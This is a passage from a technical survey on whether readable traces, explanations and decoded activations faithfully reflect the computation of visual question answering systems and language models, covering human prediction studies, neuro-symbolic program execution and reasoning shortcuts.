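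| 30% | 95% | The text often omits something that the engine uses |
| 2% | 4% | The engine hardly uses the vectors |

The vectors should come from the same step, because they may also contain the step number. As before, the pictures need to include several possible selections.

**Change a vector while its text stays the same.** Here the tester searches for a small vector $u$ such that

$$D(i_m + u) = D(i_m) \quad \text{but} \quad S(i_m + u, G, h) \neq S(i_m, G, h)$$

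where $S$ is again the set of nodes that the engine selects for a scene graph $G$ and a history vector $h$. The two invented instructions in the Neural State Machine example, both displayed as "holding", were a case of this.

Finding such a vector isn't enough to show that the decoder is unreliable, because almost any system probably has one. The number of short phrases is limited, while the instruction vector can vary continuously. The size of the smallest such $u$ matters more. If it is much larger than the usual distance between real instruction vectors with the same text, the parser may never produce anything like $i_m + u$. If it is smaller than that distance, the same text could stand for different selections in ordinary use, and the tester should look for real questions where this happens.

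A consistently wrong text could pass all three tests. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that vectors decoded as "Relate: girl, holding" always make the engine select the girl nearest to the hamburger. Exchanging these vectors with one another would change nothing. The encoder would learn to turn the phrase into a vector with the same effect, and small changes to the vector might not alter the selection. To catch the error, the tester also has to measure how well the engine's selections agree with the text.

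## Do readable traces help people predict the system?

Someone who understands how a system is answering a question should have some idea of when it will go wrong, so researchers can also test traces on the people who read them. Hu and colleagues did this with Stack-NMN in 2018, after noting that earlier papers had called modular networks interpretable without studying whether people understood them better. They asked people to rate how clear the traces were and, in a separate test, to judge whether the system had succeeded. The traces that people rated clearest did not help them most in judging success.

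### The Stack-NMN study

The study compared three networks trained on CLEVR. Two were versions of Stack-NMN, one trained with gold layouts and one without. Stack-NMN mixes nine modules at each step and displays the one with the most weight. The third was MAC, by Hudson and Manning, which also attends to particular words and image regions step by step. But MAC uses the same kind of unit for every step, so its trace has no module names.

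Workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk rated the reasoning in 200 examples from each network as clear (4), mostly clear (3), somewhat unclear (2) or unclear (1). Each example showed the highlighted words and the attention map for every step, any module names, and the final answer. For the prediction test, Hu and colleagues took 100 examples that each network got right and 100 that it got wrong, and hid the answers. Workers judged from the trace whether the network had answered correctly, so random guessing would score 50%.

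| Network | Clarity | Success judged correctly (95% interval) | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN with gold layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
| Stack-NMN without gold layouts | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

Both versions of Stack-NMN scored about a point higher than MAC for clarity. The module names probably helped, but Stack-NMN's shorter traces might have helped too, since MAC always took 12 steps and Stack-NMN took fewer on average.

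The version with gold layouts had the clearer traces, but people were barely better than chance at judging whether it succeeded. A developer who chose the version whose traces people said they understood better would have picked the less predictable one.

Hu and colleagues suspect that the gold layouts caused this. A network trained to produce them may output an intuitive layout because it imitates its training data, even if it solves the problem another way. The version trained without them isn't trained to imitate layouts, so its layouts may be more closely related to how it finds the answer. The same concern applies to LRTA's decoder.

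### How strong is the evidence?

The intervals for the two versions of Stack-NMN overlap. That doesn't rule out a real difference, but a direct comparison gives only suggestive evidence of one. The judgments were right for 125 of the 200 examples without gold layouts and 109 of the 200 with them. If the judgments were independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 18 points, and a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two versions were equally predictable. Reliably detecting a true difference of 8 points would take around 600 examples per version.

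The study also had no group that judged success without seeing a trace. People might do better than 50% just by guessing that a network will fail on long questions. In a similar test on photographs, described below, people without any explanation were right 57.5% of the time. That is inside the interval for the version without gold layouts, which had the best result in the table, so even that result doesn't establish that the trace helped.

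In the earlier test, where the engine ran only the displayed modules, the version with gold layouts lost less accuracy than the other one, so its displayed layout is close to what the engine runs. This limits what the authors' suggestion could mean. If the trace still misdescribes the computation, the most likely reason is that the modules don't do what their names suggest, which this study did not measure.

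The two versions may also have failed in different ways. The version trained with gold layouts got 3.5% of CLEVR's questions wrong, and the other got 7% wrong. That training may have removed the obvious failures, such as those with a clearly wrong layout, and left the subtle ones. Since workers saw each network's own failures, the more accurate network could have been harder to judge even if its traces were just as faithful.

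### Accurate displays that did not help

Simulatability is how well people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats it as a measure of how useful explanations are, and also mentions the view that it is a special case of faithfulness. Studies of VQA systems suggest treating simulatability and faithfulness as separate qualities, because an explanation can have either one without the other.

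Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, 2018) collected 28,000 responses from 280 workers about a VQA model without modules. Each worker saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 different images. Some workers predicted whether the model would be right, and others predicted its exact answer. They practiced on the first 50 images and were tested on the other 50.

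Practice helped when the workers could see after each guess what the model had done. Their accuracy at predicting whether the model would answer correctly rose from 62.7% to about 76%, and at predicting its exact answer from 21.3% to 51.1%. They learned the model's habits, such as often answering "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also showed some workers the model's attention maps, heatmaps of the regions that most influenced its top answer, or bars showing its confidence in its top five answers. None of the three displays made a statistically significant difference, whether or not the workers had received feedback.

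The attention maps were faithful but did not help people predict the model. They correctly show the weights that the model applied to the image, though not everything it did with the result. The heatmaps did seem to contain relevant information. A small network given the question and the heatmap predicted the model's failures with 73.1% accuracy, compared with 65% when given the question and ordinary image features. People may find such information hard to extract. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the task themselves, they found it easy to imagine patterns in the explanations.

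Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) got a more positive result in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*. In 10,513 trials, their 90 participants predicted whether a system would answer correctly. One group saw no explanations, and five groups saw attention maps, highlighted objects, text or some combination. Participants predicted more accurately with explanations, but the improvement was significant only when the system was wrong (p < 0.0001, compared with p = 0.061 when it was right).

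The choice of questions may explain part of the disagreement with Chandrasekaran and colleagues. A worker who sees the same question 100 times can learn the model's habits, which leaves less for an explanation to add. Alipour and colleagues used 3,969 different pairs of images and questions and left out counting and yes/no questions, so habits were harder to learn. But their chi-squared test assumes independent trials, and each participant contributed more than 100 trials on average, so the p-values are probably too small. Some of their explanations also contained object names and descriptions written by people, which could help a participant understand the picture without revealing anything about the system.

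Attention maps may be more helpful for learning what a system is generally good at. In *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020), groups of ten people ranked four types of question by how well a system handled them. Everyone saw the system's top five answers, and half of the groups also saw attention maps. By the end, the correlation between people's rankings and the true ranking was 0.805 with maps and 0.757 without them for one system (p = 0.07), and 0.921 with maps and 0.611 without them for another (p < 0.0001). A person could learn such a ranking without being able to predict any particular mistake.

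### Helpful text that need not be faithful

Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) report the reverse case in *Multimodal Explanations*. Their system chooses an answer, and then a separate part uses the image, the question and that answer to write a justification and highlight the evidence for it. People saw the image, the question and the correct answer, but not the system's answer, and judged whether the system had been right. Half of the system's answers were right. People judged correctly 57.5% of the time without an explanation, 61.5% with text from a version that highlighted nothing, and 70.0% with both text and highlighting.

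The text can help because it reveals the system's hidden answer. Suppose the correct answer to "Is the water calm?" is "yes", and the text mentions waves and foam. A reader can work out that the system answered "no" and was wrong. This works even if the system never used the waves to choose its answer, so the improvement to 70.0% is evidence that the text helps readers, not that it matches the system's computation.

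The same system appears in *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024), a study in which explanations misled people. The study gave several VQA systems greyscale images, while participants saw the originals in colour and did not know about the change. Half of the 160 participants saw only the systems' answers, and the other half also saw their explanations. All rated the systems' abilities from 1 to 5. If the explanations had revealed the problem, ratings for recognising colours should have fallen or stayed the same.

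The explanations raised the ratings for every ability, including colour. For the system built by Park and colleagues, the average colour rating on greyscale images rose from 1.71 to 2.25, even though Sieker and colleagues had chosen only images that the system got wrong without colour. The systems could often guess a colour from the context. For one greyscale photograph, a system answered "fall" and gave the explanation that the trees were green.

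The two studies tested different uses of the text. Readers can tell whether an answer is wrong once they work out what it was, but they can tell that a system can't see colour only if the text reflects what the system received. However, these systems had learned to write explanations like the ones people write.

A prediction test would be better evidence of faithfulness if people had to predict something the text can't state directly, such as which objects LRTA's engine selects when it applies the same instruction vector to a new picture. Comparing them with a second group that predicts without the text would show how much of their success comes from knowing how the system usually behaves.

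### Vision-language models

Vision-language models can write a fluent justification for almost any answer, which makes it harder for readers to notice mistakes. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) studied readers who can't see the image, as when a blind person asks a model about a photograph. Participants saw a question along with the answer and explanation from LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a small open model. They judged the answer correct or incorrect, or said they were unsure. Half of the 100 answers were wrong, and each condition had 30 participants and 300 judgments.

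| What participants saw with the answer | Correct judgments, leaving out "unsure" | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| Explanation and a random score | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Explanation and a quality score | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |

The quality score combines two automatic checks. One measures the share of visual details in the explanation that a second model confirms by looking at the image, and the other measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer over the alternatives. Seeing the score improved people's judgments by 11.1 points. It reduced the share of wrong answers they accepted by 15.4 points, but some of that drop may have come from seeing any score at all, since a random score reduced the share by 10 points. The random score also made people more suspicious of right answers, so it barely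 changed their overall accuracy.

In a follow-up, participants judged each answer first without the explanation and then with it. Across the seven groups that saw questions from the same dataset, the average share of "unsure" responses fell from 71% to 24%. The average accuracy of the remaining judgments hardly changed, going from about 59% to 60%. The explanations made people much more willing to decide, so they made more correct judgments but also more wrong ones.

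*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026), the newest comparable study, reports much higher figures. Its system, CoExVQA, answers questions about scanned documents. It produces a heatmap of relevant areas, draws a box around the predicted location of the answer, and then reads the answer from inside the box only. Seventeen participants evaluated 204 examples in total. They identified 88% of the correct predictions and 91% of the incorrect ones. When they answered the question from the visual explanation alone, they were correct in 88% of the cases the system had got right and 15% of those it had got wrong.

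The main results include no figures for people who judged the predictions without an explanation, so they don't show how much the explanation helped. The task is also easier than predicting Stack-NMN's success, because a person can read the text in the box and check whether it answers the question. Still, CoExVQA has an advantage over systems that write a justification afterwards. Its last step receives only the contents of the box from the document, so the box shows what that step read, though not why the system chose that region.

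This restriction made the answers less accurate. On a scale where 1 is an exact match with the correct answer, CoExVQA scored 0.43 on one dataset and 0.78 on another, while a model that can use the whole page scored 0.77 and 0.92.

The heatmap is a weaker guide than the box, because the step that draws the box also receives features of the whole page. Indrehus and colleagues tested the heatmap by blanking out the parts that overlapped with a separate estimate of which areas were relevant. Accuracy fell from 33.5% to 28.1%, but only to 32.3% when they blanked out the other parts. The relevant parts of the heatmap therefore influenced the answer, but the system kept most of its accuracy without them.

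## Does executing the readable program solve the problem?

CoExVQA's last step uses only the box that people see. A system can apply the same restriction to its instructions by running the program it displays as ordinary code. The displayed text is then the engine's input, so the two can't differ as they could in LRTA. But the computation that a word in the program triggers may still not match what a reader takes the word to mean.

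### Running a program on a table of objects

Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, built a system for CLEVR called NS-VQA. Its scene parser outlines each object and records its shape, size, colour, material and position in a table. Its question parser, a recurrent network, turns the question into a program with the same functions that Johnson and colleagues used. The executor runs the program on the table using short Python functions, none of which are learned.

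Suppose a picture contains a red rubber sphere, a blue metal cube to its right and a green metal cube to its left. To answer "What is the color of the cube right of the red rubber object?", the executor would take these steps.

| Function | Output |
|---|---|
| scene | all three objects |
| filter color: red | the sphere |
| filter material: rubber | the sphere |
| unique | the sphere |
| relate: right | the blue cube |
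| filter shape: cube | the blue cube |
| unique | the blue cube |
| query color | blue |

This trace is faithful by construction, in the sense that the functions in the left column are the ones that ran, in this order, each worked on the output in the row above, and the last output is the answer. A programmer wrote the "filter" function, so it can't take over part of the next step, as some learned modules did. The table for a whole image takes up less than 100 bytes, which leaves little room for the kind of hidden information that leaks through concept bottleneck models.

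Executing the program doesn't always determine NS-VQA's answer. If a function receives the wrong type of input, such as a number where it needs an object, NS-VQA picks a random answer from those that the last function could give.

The guarantee also covers only the executor, not how the scene parser classified the sphere as red or how the question parser produced the program. Both parsers are ordinary neural networks that needed labels. The scene parser learned from 4,000 images with every object's properties annotated. The question parser started from a few gold programs and then learned from answers. With 270 gold programs, NS-VQA answered 99.8% of CLEVR's questions correctly, but with 90 it answered only 74.4% correctly.

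CLEVR-CoGenT, in which cubes and cylinders swap colours between split A, used for training, and split B, exposed a fault in the scene parser.

| Scene parser | Accuracy on split A | Accuracy on split B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on split A | 99.8% | 63.9% |
| Then trained further on split B | 64.9% | 98.9% |
| Then trained further on both | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Trained on split A, with shape recognised from grey images | 99.6% | 98.4% |

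Yi and colleagues found that the scene parser had learned to recognise shape by colour. It would therefore tend to record a red cube as a "cylinder" in the table, and the executor would run a correct program on that wrong entry. NS-VQA did worse on split B than Johnson and colleagues' learned modules, which scored 73.7%. But because the fault was in only one part, Yi and colleagues could fix it by hiding colour from the network that recognises shape, without changing the question parser or the executor.

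### Passing soft masks between the steps

NS-VQA needs annotated objects, which few photo datasets provide in full. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) removed most of this requirement. Its system, NS-CL, learns what "red" and "cube" look like from questions and answers, without gold programs or labels for objects' properties, though it starts with an object detector trained on annotated boxes.

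To learn from answers, the system has to trace an error back through the program, which the yes-or-no selections in NS-VQA don't allow. NS-CL therefore represents a set of objects as a soft mask, a list with each object's probability of belonging to the set. Its functions are fixed formulas. If $in_i$ is the probability that object $i$ is in the incoming set, then

$$\text{filter(red)}: \; out_i = \min(in_i,\; p_i^{\text{red}}) \qquad \text{relate(left)}: \; out_i = \sum_j in_j \, p^{\text{left}}_{j,i}$$

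$$\text{exist}: \; \max_i in_i \qquad \text{count}: \; \sum_i in_i$$

Here $p_i^{\text{red}}$ is the probability that object $i$ is red, and $p^{\text{left}}_{j,i}$ is the probability that $i$ is to the left of $j$.

The operations and their order are as certain as in NS-VQA, but a display has to show the probabilities too. Four objects that are each "red" with probability 0.5 give a count of two, and so do two objects that are each "red" with probability 1. Mao and colleagues note that the values can be rounded to definite ones when the system answers questions, which removes this ambiguity.

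Another gap between words and computation is less obvious. NS-CL decides whether an object is red by comparing the object's colour vector $u_i$ with a learned vector for "red":

$$p_i^{\text{red}} = \sigma\left(\frac{\cos(u_i, v_{\text{red}}) - \gamma}{\tau}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are constants. This formula treats "red" purely as a colour. In the full version, NS-CL also learns which property each word belongs to. To decide whether two objects have the same colour, NS-CL puts $\cos(u_i, u_j)$ into the same formula, without using the names of the colours.

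Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.8 and $\tau$ is 0.1, and two objects' colour vectors lie 25 degrees from "red" on opposite sides. Each object is red with a probability of 0.74. The two vectors are 50 degrees apart, so the probability that the objects have the same colour is 0.17. A trace that named the colours would read "red", "red", "same color: no". Such cases are probably rare on CLEVR, where NS-CL identified objects' properties with about 99% accuracy, but the example shows that an exact operation may not use the readable label shown beside it.

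NS-CL scored 98.9% on CLEVR after training on 5,000 images, less than a tenth of the usual number. Like NS-VQA, it classified shapes by colour when it learned its concepts directly from split A of CoGenT. Mao and colleagues avoided this by keeping the parts that extract colour and shape fixed after earlier training, and NS-CL then scored 98.9% on split B.

### What if the system swaps red and blue?

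A system can answer every question correctly while using the wrong concepts. Suppose the only question is "Are these the same colour?", asked about pairs of objects that are each red or blue. A network labels each object separately as "red" or "blue", and a program compares the two labels. The network could match the two colours to the two words in four ways.

| Red objects / blue objects become | Two red | Two blue | One of each |
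|---|---|---|---|
| "red" / "blue" | yes | yes | no |
| "blue" / "red" | yes | yes | no |
| "red" / "red" | yes | yes | yes |
| "blue" / "blue" | yes | yes | yes |

The first two rows give the correct answer for every possible pair. In the second, the program is correct and the executor runs it exactly, but for two red objects the trace reads "blue", "blue", "same: yes". More pictures of the same kind wouldn't help tell the two rows apart, because their answers never differ.

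Soft probabilities don't help either. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the probabilities of "red" for the two objects, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ those of "blue", the probability of "yes" is

$$P(\text{yes}) = r_1 r_2 + b_1 b_2$$

Exchanging every $r$ with the matching $b$ leaves this unchanged, so training on answers can't favour the correct names.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define such a case as a reasoning shortcut: the system fits the training labels as well as any system could, but its concepts don't match the true ones. They also show how to count the possibilities. Let $g$ be the true concepts in an example, $\beta$ the fixed rule that turns concepts into an answer, and $\alpha$ a way of replacing the true concepts with others. Under some simplifying assumptions, the number of replacements that fit the training data perfectly is

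$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbf{1}\left[\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\right]$$

One of these readings is correct, and the rest are shortcuts. The example has two readings in total. With CLEVR's eight colours and every pair of colours in the training data, any ordering of the eight names works, which gives 40,320 readings.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) argues that these shortcuts come from symmetries in the rule. "Same colour" treats all colours alike, so it can't distinguish one from another. A question that names a colour breaks the symmetry. If the system must also answer "Is there a red object?", the shortcut in the second row of the table fails on the first picture with two blue objects. CLEVR has many such questions, which helps explain how NS-CL could learn the right colours from answers.

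Even on CLEVR, NS-CL learned spatial relations less accurately than colours and shapes. CLEVR has no questions directly about them. In the original questions, a "filter" step follows every "relate" step, and Mao and colleagues found that this made "left" harder to learn. They added questions such as how many objects are left of the cube, in which the relation alone determines the answer.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, say that a shortcut doesn't matter to someone who wants only accurate answers to the same kind of question, but it does matter for explanations and for reuse. In their example, a self-driving car must stop for pedestrians and red lights. It can confuse the two and still act correctly, but its explanation for stopping will be wrong. If an ambulance then uses the same concepts with a new rule that allows it to cross red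 lights in an emergency, it may drive on when pedestrians are in the road.

### Shortcuts in trained systems

Networks often learn a shortcut when one exists, though they don't have to. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato and colleagues trained systems to add two handwritten digits. The only labels were the sums, and the training data covered only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, half with two even digits and half with two odd ones.

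An earlier experiment shows that a system can add correctly while misreading the digits. Its four sums of even digits were 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. A handwritten 4 looks like a 9, and a system that reads it as 9 can still get every sum right by reading 6 as 1, 8 as 3, 0 as 5 and 2 as 7. The sums become 5 + 1, 9 + 1, 7 + 3 and 9 + 3. Trained systems often learned these wrong readings.

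The table gives F1 scores (0 to 100) on the 16 pairs for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, two systems that combine neural networks with logical rules.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog: sums | DeepProbLog: digits | Logic Tensor Networks: sums | Logic Tensor Networks: digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 0.1 | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruct the image | 79.8 | 0.1 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| Spread predictions over all digits | 98.1 | 0.1 | 81.9 | 53.9 |
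| Label some digits | 84.9 | 0.1 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| Label some digits and spread predictions | 91.9 | 88.0 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 | 96.2 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

Without a remedy, Logic Tensor Networks got nearly all the sums right while misidentifying nearly all the digits. Someone who checked only the answers would have accepted a trace that almost never matched the picture. No single remedy worked for both systems.

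The closest experiment to VQA uses rendered objects like CLEVR's. In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) gave DeepProbLog pictures of two objects and asked whether they had the same colour, the same shape, both or neither. There were ten colours and ten shapes, but the system learned them in five stages, each with two new colours and two new shapes, so it never had to distinguish colours from different stages. For colour, it only had to give the two colours in each stage different names, which it could do in 10 × 9 = 90 ways. Over five stages, that makes 90⁵, or about 5.9 billion, ways to name the colours and still answer every training question correctly.

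Without labels for colours and shapes, accuracy on new combinations of the training objects was only about 25%. All the new pictures showed objects that differed in both colour and shape, so a system that had given two colours the same name would wrongly call some of these objects the same. Labelling 12 examples per stage was enough to improve accuracy greatly if the system also kept rehearsing the concepts it had already learned. Labels without this rehearsal helped much less, because the system learned good concepts in one stage and corrupted them in the next.

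*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) includes a related task, in which a picture is positive if two objects match in both colour and shape. According to the paper, once all colours and shapes appear in training, the only shortcuts are those that attribute one object's properties to the other. This presumably excludes renamings, since swapping red and blue throughout would still give every picture the right label. Misattribution is a separate risk for readable traces. NS-CL includes features of the whole image in each object's representation, because it needs them to judge size and position, so the entry for one object may also depend on the rest of the image.

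### Ruling out shortcuts

The most reliable remedies add information that the answers lack, for example by training on several tasks that share concepts. In their digit experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained a third type of system on a few pairs of digits. When trained only on addition, it scored 99.5 on the sums and 0.0 on the digits. When trained on both addition and multiplication, it scored 100.0 on the answers and 99.8 on the digits. The equivalent for a VQA system is to train on a wide variety of questions, including some that name each concept directly.

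Another remedy is to label a few examples of each concept. In the red-and-blue case, one object labelled "red" is enough, because a system that classifies red objects as "red" must classify blue objects as "blue" to get mixed pairs right. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) applies this idea by classifying new inputs by their similarity to a few labelled examples, and *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, such methods eliminated shortcuts on digit sums and CLEVR-like scenes but not on real driving scenes, where concepts are harder to separate. Labelling concepts in full also failed there, raising the concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowering the score for driving decisions from 71.4 to 68.2.

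Restricting the network can prevent some shortcuts. When a single network read both digits together, it learned a shortcut in 96.7% of the successful DeepProbLog runs on digit sums, even though every pair of digits appeared in training. When the network read each digit separately, it learned no shortcuts in the successful runs. This restriction wouldn't prevent the red-and-blue swap, because that example already assumes the objects are processed separately. Requiring the system to reconstruct the image from its concepts wouldn't prevent the swap either, because a system that swaps two names can still tell the colours apart.

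A developer can also look for shortcuts without labelling anything. If several systems trained on the same questions answer equally well but classify different objects as red, at least one of them has learned the wrong concept. Matching classifications are weaker evidence that the systems have learned the right one, since they may all have learned the same shortcut, as with the 4 that looks like a 9.

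### Right answers from wrong programs

So far the program has been correct and the concepts wrong, but the reverse also happens. Yi and colleagues report that the program generator of Johnson and colleagues recovered only about half of the gold programs when trained on 9,000 of them. Johnson and colleagues reported an answer accuracy of 88.6% for it. If both figures describe similar systems, at least 39% of the questions got a right answer from a program that didn't match the gold one. Some of these programs would have been equivalent to the gold program, but Yi and colleagues show long programs that were wrong and still gave the right answer.

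Even when programs are executed exactly, a wrong program can be rewarded if the reward depends only on the answer. Mao and colleagues give the example of a question about the red object left of the sphere. A program that looks left of the cube may select the same object in some pictures. They point out that one picture in which the two programs give different answers is enough to expose the wrong one, and that with enough varied pictures, training gradually stops favouring it. NS-CL's final parser produced programs that gave the right answer to more than 99.9% of CLEVR's questions when run on the true scene.

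A system that writes a new program for each photograph can't rely on this, because it usually has only one picture and one question. Two such systems appeared in 2023. *Visual Programming*, by Gupta and Kembhavi, presented VisProg, in which the language model GPT-3 writes a short program after seeing a few examples. *ViperGPT*, by Surís, Menon and Vondrick, used a language model to write Python code. Both systems call existing vision models for steps such as finding objects, and neither needs training for the task.

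For the hamburger question, such a program might find the girls, take the first one in the list, and look for a red object to her left, without checking who is holding the hamburger. If the picture contains one girl, the answer is right and every line of the trace matches what ran. But unlike the decoded text in LRTA, the program contains the mistake, so a reader who knows some Python can find it without an experiment.

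Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *ViUniT*, found that 33% of the programs that gave the right answer were incorrect. To catch such programs, they adapted unit tests from software engineering, which are small checks with known results. A language model writes descriptions of pictures along with the answer a correct program should give for each, an image generator makes the pictures, and the system runs the program on them. A picture with two girls, one of them holding a hamburger, would expose the error in the program above. The system can use the test results to choose among several programs, ask for a new one or decline to answer. The tests reduced the number of programs that were right for the wrong reason by 40%, which would bring the share from a third to about a fifth, and raised accuracy by 11.4 points on average.

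Unit tests of this kind have the same limit as the training described earlier, because they check final answers. A vision model that swapped red and blue would pass every test of "same colour". This error is less likely when the program calls a model that has learned colour words from captioned photographs. But Marconato and colleagues caution in their overview that large pretrained models can also get basic concepts wrong.

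### Fixed operations and imperfect vision

An executed program can use only the operations that someone has supplied. On questions that people wrote about CLEVR images, NS-VQA scored 67.8% with 500 gold programs and 67.0% with 18,000. Johnson and colleagues' learned modules, with the same set of functions, reached 66.6%. Exact execution made almost no difference, presumably because the functions can't express many of the questions. To apply NS-CL to scenes from the game Minecraft, Mao and colleagues had to add two operations by hand, including one for questions about the closest or farthest object.

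Code written by a language model is more flexible, since Python can express nearly any combination of steps. Each step still depends on the available vision models, and when no combination of steps can answer a question, the program is often a single call to a general VQA model. Such a program accurately describes what was executed but explains very little about how the model reached its answer.

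Errors in the table also affect the program's result. In one of NS-CL's CLEVR examples, the question mentions a blue metal cylinder, but the system has classified the cylinder as rubber, so the first filter finds nothing and the program stops. A network without explicit steps might have guessed the right answer from the rest of the picture. But a developer can trace the program's failure by looking up the cylinder in the table and seeing the wrong material.

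Such errors are much more common on photographs. Tang and Ma tried to obtain a table like NS-VQA's for GQA by training a scene graph detector. They limited the detector to the 500 most common of 1,702 object classes and 50 of 310 relations. Even with 100 predictions per image, it recovered only 24.6% of the annotated relations. The hamburger question needs two relations, "holding" and "left". If each had an independent 24.6% chance of appearing in the graph, both would appear about 6% of the time. Tang and Ma judged that such graphs couldn't support all the logical operations, so their system uses LXMERT to produce the answer and gives up part of the guarantee that execution provides.

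Mao and colleagues tested NS-CL on photographs with multiple-choice questions and reported accuracy comparable to that of two networks that don't use programs. In one example, the system answered a question about a cake correctly after selecting a dish instead of the cake. This error can't be seen in the answer, but it can be seen in the trace, which shows the region the program used.

### Comparison with general vision-language models

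On CLEVR, executing a program does not reduce accuracy. NS-CL and MAC, a network without explicit programs, both scored 98.9%, and *NeSyCoCo* (2024), a later system that combines neural networks with symbolic programs, reached 99.7%. NeSyCoCo also scored 95% on a set of puzzles, and its five errors came from wrong annotations. *NePTune* (2025) quotes one of these puzzles, which asks for four objects that satisfy seven conditions. For example, the first object must be large and metal, and it must stand behind the third.

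On GQA's photographs, executed programs have been less accurate than general models. VisProg scored 50.5% and ViperGPT 48.1%, each about three points more than a vision-language model it used as a component. In the 2025 work on probabilistic graphs, the programs that DeepSeek-V3 wrote reached 54.7% after the vision models were trained. By comparison, LXMERT scored 60.33% in 2019, and LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small general model from 2023, scored 62.0%.

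The tests behind these figures differed. VisProg was tested on a sample of the questions, and LXMERT and LLaVA had trained on GQA, while VisProg and ViperGPT had not. Some of the gap therefore reflects exposure to GQA's questions and preferred answers. Tang and Ma's comparison is fairer because their system and LXMERT both trained on GQA. Their system, which uses a program, scored 1.8 points lower than LXMERT.

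## Do text decoders report what is in the vectors of language models?

LXMERT and LLaVA have no program to execute, so reading their intermediate steps would require a decoder, as in LRTA. The most direct tests of whether a decoder's text is based on the vector or on context have been done on language models. In those tests, some decoders' answers came largely from the decoders' own knowledge.

### Putting one model's vector into another

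A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and computes a vector for each token at each layer. In 2024, Ghandeharioun and colleagues published Patchscopes, which uses a second language model to decode these vectors. A researcher could use it to investigate whether a model has recognised the city in "the city with the Eiffel Tower".

1. The target model, which is the one under study, reads the phrase.
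2. The researcher copies the vector of the last token at one layer.
3. A second model, often a copy of the first, reads a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and the researcher puts the copied vector in place of one of its own.
4. The second model continues the prompt. If it writes "Paris", the researcher takes this as a sign that the vector contained the city.

A copy of the target model can decode the target's vectors without training, because it already works with vectors of the same kind. But the results can be poor. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) applied the method to vectors from scientific documents. When the prompt asked for the document's topic, the model generated a reply that the document was empty. A prompt that began like an abstract worked better, but 100 of the 500 outputs collapsed into repetition.

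LatentQA (Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains the decoder to answer questions about vectors. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, an existing language model writes a prompt that gives the target model some attribute, such as a goal or a persona, along with a question about that attribute and the answer. The decoder learns to produce the answer from the target's vectors and the question. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) added classification tasks and the task of predicting the text around a vector, which consistently improved the decoders. In one example, the target had learned to hint at the word "tree" without ever saying it, and the decoder named the word.

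The answers in LatentQA's training data serve the same purpose as LRTA's gold instructions, but they describe the target model's prompt rather than any step of its computation. A decoder could therefore do well by recovering the prompt from the vectors and using it to answer the questions.

### Does the decoder need the vectors?

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They use "privileged information" to mean information that someone can get from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They used six kinds of question from earlier evaluations of these decoders, such as which currency a country uses or which constellation a star belongs to. As a control, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the question, but no vectors.

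| Model | LatentQA | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

The control did at least as well as either decoder on average, so these questions can't show that a decoder has learned anything about the target beyond the text it read. But with Llama, LatentQA was significantly better than the control at naming athletes' sports (84% to 76%) and positions (66% to 59%). Style may explain this, because an answer had to appear within the first 20 tokens and LatentQA had trained its decoder to be brief.

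Despite the equal scores, the decoders could have reached their answers by reading the target's knowledge from the vectors. Li and colleagues therefore checked whether the vectors contain enough of the input text for a decoder to recover it and answer from its own knowledge. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the vectors, then had an ordinary copy of Llama answer from the reconstruction. With all of a text's vectors from one layer, this also scored 64% on average. With a single vector it scored about 30%, compared with 38% for Patchscopes, which had the advantage of producing many outputs and getting credit if any contained the answer.

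### Facts that only one of the models knows

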